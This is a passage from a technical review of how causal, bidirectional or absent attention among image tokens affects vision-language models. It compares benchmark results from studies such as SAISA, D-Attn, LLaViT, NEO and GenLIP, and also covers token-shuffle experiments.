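In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) come close to answering whether a decoder can use such scores without retraining. They connected a vision encoder to Qwen3-14B, a text-only language model, and trained only the projector between them, so the decoder kept the weights it had learned from causal text. They trained one projector with causal attention over the image tokens and one with bidirectional attention, and tested each with the mask it was trained with. With the image in its usual place in the user's message, the causal version scored 55.3% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and the bidirectional version scored 53.4%. On the harder MMMU-Pro the scores were 33.2% and 33.6%, and on six single-image tasks from the BLINK benchmark they were 49.7% and 48.6%.

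The largest difference, on MMMU, is about one standard error for a test of 805 questions. Lee and colleagues trained each version once and call such rankings "observations, not laws". They also found that the mask had no consistent effect on the speed of learning. In every run, the training loss stayed on a plateau for hundreds of steps and then dropped sharply. With the image inside the message, the drop came earlier under the causal mask (step 647) than under the bidirectional one (step 765). With the image at the start of the sequence, it came earlier under the bidirectional mask (step 895) than under the causal one (step 1,230).

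The frozen decoder had no more training in attending to later tokens than the LLaVA model that lost 6 to 7 points. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is loose. But a projector can learn to produce image tokens that suit the decoder under whichever mask it uses, and training that small network may be enough to avoid most of the damage from a mask the decoder wasn't trained with.

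## Removing attention among patches altogether

Lifting the mask mostly produced small gains, as one would expect if the vision encoder had already done nearly all the useful mixing of patches. A more drastic way to test this is to train a decoder in which no patch attends to any other patch. If the model answers just as well, the decoder doesn't need attention among patches, so it doesn't matter how that attention is masked. Two research groups tried this in 2025 and reported no overall loss, but a third made almost the same change and reported large losses.

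### Why the decoder might not need it

*EE-MLLM* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for calling attention among image tokens redundant. The encoder has already exchanged information between patches, and text tokens in the decoder can collect and combine information from all of them. For example, to work out whether a cup is left of a plate, a question token can attend to the patches of both objects and relate them.

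The argument is stronger in the usual layout, where the question comes after the image, because image tokens can then attend only to the encoder's output and a fixed system prompt. The decoder's attention weights are also less suited to images than CLIP's, since they were trained mainly on text and in one direction, while CLIP's were trained on images in both directions. The decoder has knowledge of language that the encoder lacks, but this can reach an image token through the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

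If patches don't need to attend to each other in either direction, the direction of attention doesn't matter. But direction might also matter little because patches need context from each other in the decoder and get enough of it through a causal mask. In that case, removing attention among patches would hurt performance, even though making it two-way would help little. The experiments compare only causal attention with no attention. If the two score the same, causal attention adds nothing, but two-way attention still could.

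### Skipping the attention update in LLaVA-1.5

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SAISA*, call their version "no attention among visual tokens", or NAAViT. In an ordinary decoder layer, attention computes an output o_i for every token and adds it, after a linear map W_O, to the token's state x_i. NAAViT does this only for text tokens:

$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i \text{ is an image token} \\ x_i + W_O\,o_i & \text{if } i \text{ is a text token} \end{cases}$$

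Image tokens still supply keys and values, so text tokens can attend to them as before. But the image tokens have no queries, so they receive no information from each other or from the system prompt.

In a pilot experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with this rule in every layer but kept the feed-forward layers for image tokens. They then built SAISA, which drops those feed-forward layers as well. Each of SAISA's 32 decoder layers has its own small projector that converts the encoder's output directly into that layer's input, so the decoder never updates the image tokens.

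| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Pilot | Full SAISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 35.7 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.7 |
| MMBench in Chinese | 58.3 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| POPE | 86.8 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| OK-VQA | 53.4 | 56.0 | 56.8 |
| GQA | 62.0 | – | 60.9 |
| SEED-Bench, images | 66.1 | – | 64.5 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | – | 56.8 |
| MME, perception (points) | 1511 | – | 1462 |

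The pilot matched or beat LLaVA-1.5 on all six of its tests, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that attention among image tokens is highly redundant. These scores can fairly be read as showing that removing this attention does no harm, but probably not that it improves the model. The causal CLIP model that Wu and colleagues trained with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe scored 68.7 on ScienceQA, the same as the pilot, and 66.4 on MMBench, higher than the pilot. The baseline in the table may therefore be a slightly weaker run.

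Full SAISA lost on all of the last four rows, which the pilot's results don't include. These rows cover relations between objects (GQA), reading text (TextVQA) and a broad range of perception, all of which could plausibly depend on details spread over several patches. Full SAISA also removed the feed-forward layers, so the losses can't be attributed to removing attention alone.

With 64 text tokens, SAISA needs 2.86 trillion operations to process an image and prompt, about a third of the 8.53 trillion that LLaVA-1.5 needs. With 128 text tokens, the time to process the input falls from 64.4 to 37.1 milliseconds.

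### From V² to V

A model with V image tokens normally computes on the order of V² attention weights among them. Under a causal mask, 576 tokens give 576 × 577/2 = 166,176 weights per attention head per layer. Five times as many tokens give about 25 times as many weights.

Kuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D-Attn*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, reduce this to order V by letting each image token attend only to itself. In the attention formula, a_ij becomes 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the output of token i is just its own value vector:

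$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j = v_i$$

The model computes no attention scores among patches. Unlike in NAAViT, each image token still passes through the value and output matrices, so the attention block transforms it, but without information from other tokens. EE-MLLM uses the same arrangement.

Text tokens still attend to both images and text. The first version of the paper, *Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models* (2025), shows how to compute the two parts separately and merge them. If s_tj is the score of text token t for token j, then

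$$o_t = \alpha\,o_t^{\text{image}} + (1-\alpha)\,o_t^{\text{text}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} e^{s_{tj}} + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{s_{tj}}}$$

Here the two outputs on the right come from attention to image tokens only and to text tokens only. Their weighted sum exactly equals ordinary attention, but computing them separately lets the designers treat the image part differently. They used this to make a second change, removing rotary position encoding from the attention between text and image so that a patch's distance from the question no longer affects its score. They added learned position vectors to the image tokens instead.

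D-Attn as a whole beat an ordinary causal model, trained on the same data, on all ten image benchmarks. That result combines the two changes. An experiment with Mistral-7B as the decoder separates them:

| Test | Causal attention | Self only | Self only, no text-image distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.8 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| TextVQA | 62.2 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| MME (points) | 1533 | 1508 | 1599 |
| MMBench | 70.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
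| SEED-Bench, images | 70.5 | 70.7 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench in the Wild | 70.7 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| MMStar | 36.8 | 32.6 | 38.3 |

Removing attention among patches raised four scores and lowered three. Kuo and colleagues describe this as comparable performance, which is reasonable on average. But the score fell by 4.2 points on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers selected questions that can't be answered without the image. Nearly all of D-Attn's advantage comes from the change to position encoding. Kuo and colleagues didn't try that change with causal attention among the patches, so it's unclear whether that combination would have done better.

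Each training step took 2.24 seconds instead of 11.25, and the number of image tokens that fit in memory rose from about 9,000 to 74,000. These gains may be smaller in a system that already uses FlashAttention, a faster way to compute ordinary attention, which Kuo and colleagues treat as a separate improvement.

The supplement to *D-Attn* (2025) extends the test to video, where the encoder can't have mixed information between frames because it processes each one separately. Scores out of 5 hardly changed. Correctness rose from 2.2 to 2.4 and consistency from 2.3 to 2.6, while understanding of time fell from 2.1 to 2.0. Text tokens can combine what they collect from several frames, as in the cup-and-plate example. *D-Attn* suggests that image tokens exchange information indirectly through text tokens, but that can't be literally true because image tokens in the model receive nothing from text.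 The model could take up to 1,156 frames, compared with 140 for the causal model, which may have hidden a loss from removing attention among image tokens.

### Where removing attention did harm

*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, which introduced LLaViT, reports the opposite result. In its deletion test, as in the SAISA pilot, image tokens skip the attention update in every layer but still pass through the feed-forward layers. Each model without this attention received the same training as its baseline.

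The test covered 17 benchmarks in four groups. With Qwen2.5-3B as the decoder, the average on vision-centric tests fell from 39.3 to 24.9, and the average on tests of reading text (optical character recognition, or OCR) and charts fell from 27.4 to 10.7. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same averages fell from 45.0 to 40.8 and from 31.8 to 27.6.

The smaller model lost most of its ability to read. Its score fell from 32.3 to 3.7 on OCRBench and from 22.8 to 9.1 on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. The damage extended well beyond reading, with MMBench falling from 71.0 to 46.0. ScienceQA, whose questions can often be answered from knowledge alone, fell only from 73.4 to 71.0.

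MMVP, one of the two vision-centric tests, consists of questions about pairs of similar images. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so guessing between two options would score 25%. The 3-billion-parameter baseline scored 24.0, no better than guessing, and the model without attention scored 8.0. A score so far below guessing suggests that the model often gave the same answer for both images. Full SAISA scored 26.0 and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7, but both scores are close to the guessing level, so they are weak evidence about whether SAISA's image tokens are as good.

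The paper suggests why the decoder's processing matters. When image tokens enter the decoder, the word vectors closest to them are mostly unrelated to the picture. At the decoder's output, the predictions at the same positions often fit the picture. For example, patches of a cat produce "tail" and "belly". The decoder seems to translate image tokens gradually into something close to words. Feed-forward layers could do some of this translation, so it doesn't prove that patches need to attend to each other. The deletion test is better evidence for that.

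### How much depends on the direction

LLaViT makes three changes to the LLaVA design. It gives image tokens their own query, key and value matrices, which are copied from the text matrices and then trained separately. It uses bidirectional attention among image tokens. It also combines features from layers 5, 15 and 23 of CLIP, so that each image token carries both local detail and a summary of the scene. The separate matrices increase the parameter count by 5 to 12%. In an example with 576 image tokens and 448 text tokens, bidirectional attention adds about 1.4% to the decoder's computation.

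The three together raised the 3-billion-parameter model's vision-centric average by 8.3 points and its OCR and chart average by 4.8. To isolate the mask, one has to compare the model that has only separate matrices with the model that has separate matrices and bidirectional attention. The table sets these changes beside the effect of deleting the attention from the baseline, all in points:

| Test group | 3B, attention deleted | 3B, mask lifted | 7B, attention deleted | 7B, mask lifted |
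|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-centric | −14.4 | +0.7 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| OCR and charts | −16.7 | +1.4 | −4.2 | +1.4 |
| Knowledge | −2.9 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| General | −15.7 | +0.4 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

In these models, attention among patches matters even though its direction matters little. Having causal attention among patches helps much more than making it two-way, especially in the smaller model. Separate matrices alone raised vision-centric scores by 5.4 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.2 in the larger one, more than the mask did.

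The small gain on reading is more credible than most gains of its size. All five OCR and chart tests improved in both models. A second comparison added the bidirectional mask to models that already had separate matrices and features from three CLIP layers, and the OCR and chart average rose by 0.4 points in the smaller model and 1.0 in the larger. Across the four pairs of models, 18 of 20 test scores rose, one stayed level and one fell. Tests within a pair aren't independent, because they share the same training runs, but an average gain in all four pairs is unlikely to be pure luck. Results on the other groups of tests are less consistent. In the second comparison, the larger model gained 1.9 points on vision-centric tests and lost 1.1 on knowledge.

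All of these comparisons use separate matrices for image tokens. The retrained LLaVA models that use the same matrices for image and text showed almost no gain on TextVQA with CLIP. A decoder may need separate weights for images to make much use of the extra connections.

### Why the studies disagree

| | SAISA pilot | D-Attn | LLaViT's deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP, frozen | SigLIP, trained with the decoder | CLIP, frozen |
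| Decoder | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Training examples | 1.2 million | 2.5 million | 1.3 million |
| Attention update of image tokens | Removed | Reduced to the token's own value | Removed |
| Feed-forward layers for image tokens | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Tests of text, charts and documents | None | TextVQA | TextVQA, OCRBench, ChartQA, DocVQA, InfoVQA |

The pilot and the deletion test made the same change to their decoders, so a difference in what they removed can't explain the conflict between SAISA and LLaViT. They also used the same encoder and the same 665,000 instruction examples, but they used different decoders, benchmarks, and captions for the first training stage.

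Differences in benchmarks probably explain much of the disagreement at 7 billion parameters. LLaViT's larger model lost 4.2 points on vision-centric tests and on text and charts, but only 1.5 to 1.9 on general and knowledge tests, which are closer to what the SAISA pilot measured. Variation between training runs could easily hide losses that small. Scoring the pilot on ChartQA and DocVQA would be a simple check. Scores can also differ between laboratories on the same test. On MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7 in Yuan and colleagues' evaluation and 20.0 in Kuo and colleagues' evaluation.

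D-Attn is harder to fit into this explanation because its TextVQA score rose by 1.2 points when attention among patches was removed. The score may have risen because Kuo and colleagues trained the encoder together with the decoder, so the encoder could learn to supply context that the decoder no longer provided. In the other two studies, CLIP stayed frozen. The value and output matrices that D-Attn keeps may also help by giving each image token more processing.

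SAISA's comparisons between encoders also hint at this. With Vicuna as the decoder, full SAISA gained 0.4 points on GQA with SigLIP, lost 1.1 with CLIP, and lost 3.4 with ConvNeXt, a convolutional encoder that spreads information between neighbouring regions instead of using attention over the whole image. This order would make sense if the decoder normally supplies context missing from the encoder's output. But each figure comes from a single pair of models, and the average over seven tests with ConvNeXt rose from 58.3 to 59.5.

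The collapse of the 3-billion-parameter model is still the hardest result to explain. A smaller decoder has less capacity to relate patches through its text tokens, so it may depend more on image tokens that already carry those relations. But size alone seems too weak an explanation. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) trained models with decoders of 2 and 3 billion parameters in which image tokens never enter the decoder's sequence. Text tokens attend to them through separate cross-attention layers, and neither attention nor feed-forward layers update the image tokens. Under identical training, these models came within a few percent of ordinary ones on most benchmarks. They had advantages that LLaViT's test model lacked, including separate attention weights for images and a newer encoder that was partly trained with the rest of the model. Earlier cross-attention models lagged most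 on charts and documents, the kind of test on which LLaViT's models also lost heavily.

Training may also have gone badly in LLaViT's smaller model. The model did badly on almost everything that depends on the image, as it would if it had got stuck on a plateau like the one in Lee and colleagues' training runs. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show whether the deletion regularly causes the collapse.

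Attention among patches could also matter in some layers and not in others. According to *ShortV* (2025), LLaVA-type models keep their performance when image tokens stay frozen in about 60% of the decoder's layers (19 layers in the 7-billion-parameter models), and keep more than 90% of it when image tokens are frozen in about 80%. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, found that image tokens adjust briefly in the early layers and then change little in structure. When they replaced the image tokens in a late layer with those from an earlier one, the model's captions kept almost the same meaning.

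A caption can keep its meaning while the model misreads a digit, so this test would miss some of the damage that showed up in LLaViT's OCR scores. Text tokens could also still attend to the substituted image tokens, and that access matters. When Ghosh and colleagues removed image tokens entirely after a chosen layer, captions got much worse if the cut came early, while single-token answers held up better. Late layers evidently still need access to the image tokens even where updating those tokens helps little. If most of the useful updating happens in early layers, the causal mask can do most of its harm there too, which fits the steep early rise in segmentation scores for Wu and colleagues' models.

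## Causal attention with no vision encoder before it

Some models have no vision encoder and pass patches of pixels straight to a transformer. Under a causal mask, the first patch's representation can draw only on its own pixels and any text before it. No encoder has added information from later patches, so any harm from the mask should be clearest in these models.

### A causal decoder as an image classifier

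An early test used images without text. In *Adapting LLaMA Decoder to Vision Transformer* (April 2024), Wang, Shao and colleagues tried to turn the decoder design of Meta's LLaMA into an image classifier, which they called iLLaMA. They started from two Vision Transformers, with 5.7 million and 86 million parameters, and replaced their parts with LLaMA's one at a time. After each change they retrained the models on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

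A Vision Transformer usually has a class token, a learned vector placed before the patches, whose final state goes to the classifier. When Wang and colleagues added the causal mask, training failed and accuracy stayed at 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes. They call this "attention collapse". The class token came first in the sequence, so it could attend only to itself. Because it starts as the same vector for every image, its final state was also the same for every image, and training could not raise accuracy above chance.

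Moving the class token to the end solves the problem without changing the mask, because the token can then attend to all 196 patches in every layer. To check the explanation, Wang and colleagues also left the token in first place and lifted the mask for that token alone. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly:

| Attention | 5.7 million parameters | 86 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
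| Bidirectional | 74.5 | 81.7 |
| Causal, class token first | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Causal, class token last | 71.9 | 80.6 |
| Causal, class token first but exempt from the mask | 72.5 | 80.4 |

With the class token at the end, the mask lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. In the last row, the exempt class token collected information from the whole image in the first layer, and every patch could attend to it from the second layer on. Even the first patch therefore had indirect access to the full image through a single vector, but accuracy remained 2.0 and 1.3 points below that of the bidirectional models.

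Wang and colleagues then recovered some of the loss with a soft mask, which starts training with bidirectional attention and gradually makes it causal. It multiplies the attention weights by a table S:

$$O = \big(\mathrm{softmax}(A) \odot S\big)\,V, \qquad S = \alpha B + (1-\alpha)\,C$$

Here A holds the attention scores and V the value vectors, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. B is all ones, while C has ones for the token itself and earlier tokens and zeros for later tokens. The factor α falls from 1 to 0 early in training, for example over the first 50 of 300 epochs (passes through the data). When it fell in one step, accuracy dropped sharply but ended higher than without the soft mask. The gain was 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger. Changes to position encoding and data augmentation also helped, and the final models reached 75.0% and 81.6%. A bidirectional model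 might have gained from those changes too, so the final scores don't show that the mask no longer lowered accuracy.

The best result, 86.0%, came from a model with 310 million parameters. Wang and colleagues first trained it on ImageNet-21K, which has 11 million images, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K at 384 × 384 pixels. They list a Vision Transformer of about the same size at 85.2%. The result shows that a causal model can classify images very well, but the comparison doesn't show whether the mask reduces accuracy, because the two models differ in much more than the mask.

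Classification also suits a causal model, since only the class token needs access to the whole image. Segmentation needs a good vector for every patch. On ADE20K, the two smaller iLLaMA models scored 37.7 and 45.1 mIoU, about 2 points below Vision Transformers of the same sizes, even though the iLLaMA models classified images slightly better than the Vision Transformers they started from. Wang and colleagues suspect that the causal mask lowered the segmentation scores. With CLIP in front of the decoder, Wu and colleagues found a difference of only 0.4 points between attention masks on the same dataset, using a simpler probe.

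They also report that causal attention maps had a higher rank (roughly, more independent rows), which they take as a sign that the model can learn more complex representations. In one attention head, it took the 129 largest singular values to reach 80% of the total, compared with 81 in the Vision Transformer. But a causal mask raises the rank by itself. If every token spreads its attention evenly, a bidirectional map has 197 identical rows and a rank of 1, while the causal version has the full rank of 197.

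### Raw patches in a language model

Encoder-free vision-language models put image patches and text into one decoder. *The Scalability of Simplicity* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early ones, including EVE, SOLO and Mono-InternVL, kept the causal mask for images. The paper's model, SAIL, starts from the language model Mistral-7B and converts each patch into an image token with a single linear map. It uses bidirectional image attention so that each image token can draw on spatial relations across the whole picture.

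They tested this choice on a version with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 128 million image-text pairs. The bidirectional version scored 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than a causal one on four tests, and 20.1 versus 16.2 on TextVQA. But the two versions also used different position encodings. The causal one numbered the patches in one line, with a separator after each row, while the bidirectional one used M-RoPE, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from the mask.

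Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Words*, varied image attention and position encoding separately. Their encoder-free model, NEO, also uses bidirectional image attention, so that the decoder can relate patches as a vision encoder would. Its position encoding adds extra dimensions to the queries and keys for height and width, so the attention score depends separately on the vertical and horizontal distances between patches. For the comparison, they built small versions on Qwen3-1.7B, all with the same number of extra dimensions, and trained them on 20 million image-text pairs and 2 million instruction examples.

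| Position encoding | Image attention | Average of ten tests | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | Causal | 39.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 16.2 | 40.2 |
| One axis | Bidirectional | 39.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 40.8 |
| Height and width | Causal | 40.3 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 40.2 |
| Height and width | Bidirectional | 44.0 | 30.6 | 23.2 | 24.1 | 40.7 |

Removing the causal mask raised the average score by 0.7 points when the position encoding used one axis and by 3.7 points when it used separate axes for height and width, so how much the mask lowers scores depends on the position encoding. Most of the larger gain came from four tests of reading charts, infographics and text, which rose by 6.5 points on average. The other six tests rose by an average of 1.9 points.

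One possible reason is that access to later patches helps little if the decoder can't easily tell where they are. NEO accepts images of any shape, so with one-axis positions the number of steps from a patch to the one directly below it varies with the image's width. Diao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Even the one-axis models had some information about location, because NEO adds a two-axis position code to the patches at the input.

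NEO made almost the same change as SAIL, from causal attention with one-axis positions to bidirectional attention with M-RoPE, and its TextVQA score rose from 16.2 to 20.4. Removing the causal mask alone accounted for only 1.2 of those 4.2 points. Much of SAIL's gain may therefore come from M-RoPE, or from combining it with bidirectional attention. NEO did not test M-RoPE with a causal mask, which would show how the gain divides.

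An 11-point gain on ChartQA is too large to be ordinary variation between training runs. But these models were at an early stage of learning to read. The finished 2-billion-parameter NEO, trained on far more data, scores 81.2 on ChartQA. Diao and colleagues didn't train a causal version to that level, so more training might close the gap or widen it.

### GenLIP and sinks without a causal mask

*Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GenLIP, a single transformer trained from random weights only to predict the caption that follows an image. After training, it serves as a vision encoder for other models. GenLIP uses a prefix-LM mask, which makes image attention bidirectional because the prefix contains only the image. As a frozen encoder for a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, GenLIP averaged 62.6 over 14 benchmarks. SigLIP 2 of the same size averaged 60.6 after training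 on five times as many samples.

In the first version, much of the attention from both image and caption tokens went to the first token in the sequence, the top-left patch, which acted as an attention sink. Fang and colleagues explain that under bidirectional attention, some image tokens can gather information from all the others and become summaries of the image. Caption tokens can then rely on a few of these summaries, so training does little to keep the other image tokens distinct.

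In GenLIP, a sink formed at the top-left patch without a causal mask over the image tokens. A common explanation of sinks is that the first token attracts attention because a causal mask makes it the only one visible to every other token. In GenLIP, every image token is visible to every other image token and to the whole caption, so the mask gives the top-left patch no special status, although its position in the corner might. A causal mask would also prevent this particular shortcut at the first patch, because that patch's state could contain nothing about the rest of the image. Fang and colleagues didn't report a causal version, so it's unclear whether one would have a weaker sink or just a different kind.

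Their remedy is a gate on the output of attention. If X contains the states entering a layer and A is the attention output,

$$G = \sigma(XW_g + b_g), \qquad \tilde{A} = G \odot A$$

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and the model learns W_g and b_g. Each token can thereby scale down what attention adds to its state. The gate reduced the sink and the sudden jumps in training loss. It also improved the image tokens. A small classifier trained on GenLIP's frozen outputs reached 76.2% on ImageNet without the gate and 83.1% or 84.3% with it, depending on the stage of training. Adding register tokens, extra tokens meant to absorb the unwanted attention, worked less well. In a smaller experiment with 1 billion training samples, models with one and four registers averaged 53.3 and 55.1 on the 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.3 for the gate.

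The size of these effects matters for judging the mask. Bidirectional attention gives patches more context, but it worked well in GenLIP only after a change to the attention layer that did not affect which tokens were visible.

### The cost in training compute

Small models can't show whether the cost of a causal mask grows or shrinks with scale. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained a series of encoder-free models with 1.1 to 44 billion parameters, of which 71 million to 2.4 billion were active for any one token. They used bidirectional image attention because the decoder had to take over the encoder's work, then repeated the series with a causal mask. They compared the compute C that each version needed to reach the same loss λ:

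$$\text{efficiency gain} = \frac{C_{\text{bidirectional}}(\lambda)}{C_{\text{causal}}(\lambda)}$$

A value above 1 favours the causal mask. The causal mask needed about 1% more compute on text that accompanies images (an average value of 0.990) and about 1% less on plain text (1.011). Removing the encoder made a much bigger difference. At the largest budget in the main comparison, encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much decoder compute as models with a pretrained encoder.

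The advantage of bidirectional attention on image-text data grew with compute, but the experiments covered only a tenfold range, up to 10²¹ operations. Chen and colleagues estimate that Kimi K2.5, a recent flagship model, took about 10²⁵ operations to train. They also didn't retune the training settings for the causal mask, which may have disadvantaged it slightly.

A 1% penalty seems hard to reconcile with NEO's 3.7 points. Position encoding may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues marked rows and columns only at the input and used standard rotary encoding in the decoder. In NEO, the mask mattered little when the attention scores did not represent height and width separately. Loss may also be a poor measure of what a model gets from an image.

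Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, show that overall loss can be a poor measure of how much a model uses the layout of an image. They shuffled the image's patches and called the resulting increase in loss layout information. Their encoder-free models all used bidirectional image attention. In one with 323 million parameters, the loss on document images fell by 0.83 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens. Layout information at the end was only 0.06 nats, so nearly all the improvement came from predicting language better. Two smaller models that differed in batch size reached almost the same overall loss, but one had 0.27 nats of layout information on captioned images and the other 0.20. A causal and a bidirectional model with similar losses could differ in the same way, and Chen and colleagues would have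 missed this because they compared the masks only by loss.

Access to the whole image was also far from enough for these models to learn to read. With a frozen, pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, the 323-million-parameter decoder had 0.70 nats of layout information on documents. Ge and colleagues then gave a smaller decoder an encoder of the same design with random weights and trained both together. After 8 billion tokens, this decoder had 0.007 nats, less than the 0.018 nats of a decoder with no encoder. A longer run might change this, but so far the benefit has come from what the encoder learned in pretraining, not simply from letting patches attend to each other.

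A causal mask also does not prevent a model from learning layout. Ge and colleagues measured 0.72 nats in the finished Mono-InternVL-2B, which Lei and colleagues list as causal, and 0.60 in the bidirectional NEO-9B. Mono-InternVL trained on several times as many image-text pairs as NEO, so the mask may have slowed learning without limiting how much the model eventually learned.

Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that text before the image hardly affected image tokens in roughly the first 12 of 48 layers of Gemma 4 12B and the first 10 of 42 in Inkling-Small. These layers seem to act as a vision encoder, so any harm from a causal mask should arise mostly there. Training one model with the mask lifted only in early layers, and another with it lifted only in late ones, would test this. None of these studies did so, and none measured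 accuracy patch by patch under both masks, as Wu and colleagues did for LLaVA. The direct evidence that early patches are harmed most therefore comes from models in which an encoder had already given them context.

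## Shuffling the image tokens

An easy way to test whether a decoder relies on raster order, which is only a convention, is to give a trained model its image tokens in a different order. In LLaVA-1.5, even a random order changes most benchmark scores by only a point or two. The encoder may have stored each patch's location in its vector, which would let the decoder recover the arrangement from tokens in any order. The small changes are therefore not enough to show that the decoder treats an image as a "bag of tokens", a collection with no arrangement, as some researchers have concluded.

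### Three tests with similar names

A token shuffle reorders the image tokens between the encoder and the decoder. The encoder has already processed the intact picture, so each token keeps its content, including any information about the patch's location and surroundings. Its position in the decoder's sequence changes, which in LLaVA affects which patches it can attend to and its RoPE distance from other tokens.

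A patch shuffle cuts up the picture itself and rearranges the pieces before the encoder processes them. Each piece keeps its pixels, but the shuffle breaks up objects that span several pieces, and the encoder encodes each piece's new location. The decoder then receives a normally ordered sequence of tokens for a scrambled picture.

A mirror test reverses the order of the columns or the rows. Neighbouring patches stay adjacent and only the direction changes, so a model that relied on the order should answer "right" where it used to answer "left". Researchers can mirror the pixels, the encoder's position codes, the decoder's position numbers or the order of the tokens, separately or together. All these tests change the input to a model that is already trained, whereas training a model on a reversed order lets the decoder adapt to it.

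Position embeddings account for the difference between a token shuffle and a patch shuffle. A patch shuffle moves the pixels without moving their position embeddings. Kutscher and colleagues proved that moving patches together with their embeddings only reorders the output of an encoder with full self-attention, so the decoder would receive the same sequence as after a token shuffle.

### Which patches gain context and which lose it

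Suppose a token shuffle puts the nine patches of a 3×3 image in the order 4, 8, 0, 6, 2, 7, 1, 5, 3. The causal mask now follows this list:

| Patch | Place in the image | Patches it sees in raster order | Patches it sees after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top left | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | Top middle | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | Top right | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | Middle left | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | Centre | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | Middle right | 6 | 8 |
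| 6 | Bottom left | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | Bottom middle | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | Bottom right | 9 | 2 |

The centre patch now attends only to itself, while the patch to its left attends to the whole image. Five patches gain a total of 16 connections, and the other four lose 16. The total number of connections is the same for any order, because exactly one patch in each pair can attend to the other.

Shuffling the image tokens changes which patches lack context, but not the total amount of missing context. If scores stay about the same, that suggests it matters little which patches lack context, but the causal mask could still be lowering scores in both orders.

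### Scores after a token shuffle

An early test on several models comes from Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*. They shuffled the image tokens of three models from the LLaVA family, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment five times. Each cell gives the normal score, then the score with shuffled tokens:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision |
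|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 34.7 → 36.0 | 36.7 → 37.3 | 60.7 → 59.3 |
| Q-Bench | 59.7 → 59.6 | 63.6 → 62.5 | 77.3 → 77.0 |
| MME (points) | 1850 → 1875 | 1874 → 1890 | 1983 → 1964 |
| MMStar | 34.2 → 33.3 | 37.8 → 36.9 | 59.9 → 54.9 |
| MM-Vet | 31.5 → 30.4 | 43.5 → 43.4 | 57.8 → 47.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench in the Wild | 67.5 → 66.2 | 75.5 → 75.8 | 87.4 → 82.3 |
| MathVista | 24.7 → 21.2 | 32.0 → 21.7 | 61.8 → 53.5 |
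| ScienceQA | 65.6 → 65.4 | 62.1 → 62.1 | 94.0 → 89.2 |
| ChartQA | 16.9 → 14.1 | 66.1 → 34.6 | 93.5 → 58.3 |
| AI2D | 53.3 → 52.7 | 64.0 → 64.0 | 81.3 → 75.6 |

Lee, Ko and colleagues conclude that such models are largely insensitive to the order of image tokens, and describe the average losses of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT as small. But their averages combine percentage scores with scores on MME, which has a scale in the thousands. In the average, LLaVA-NeXT's 16-point gain on MME cancels about half of its 31.5-point loss on ChartQA, a chart-reading test. Without MME, the average losses are 1.0 points for LLaVA-1.5, 4.8 for LLaVA-NeXT and 8.4 for LLaVA-OneVision.

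Models that were better at reading charts had more accuracy to lose when the image tokens were shuffled. LLaVA-1.5 answered only 17% of the ChartQA questions correctly before shuffling, so its loss of 2.8 points is weak evidence about whether reading a chart requires the tokens to be in the right order.

MathVista, a test of math questions with figures, has a similar problem. Lee, Ko and colleagues also replaced its pictures with ones that an image generator made from captions, which left out or distorted most of the numbers and curves. LLaVA-1.5 still scored 22.9%, compared with 24.7% for the real pictures. For questions without answer options, it replied "1" 81% of the time. Because the model makes so little use of the picture, shuffling the image tokens can't lower its score much.

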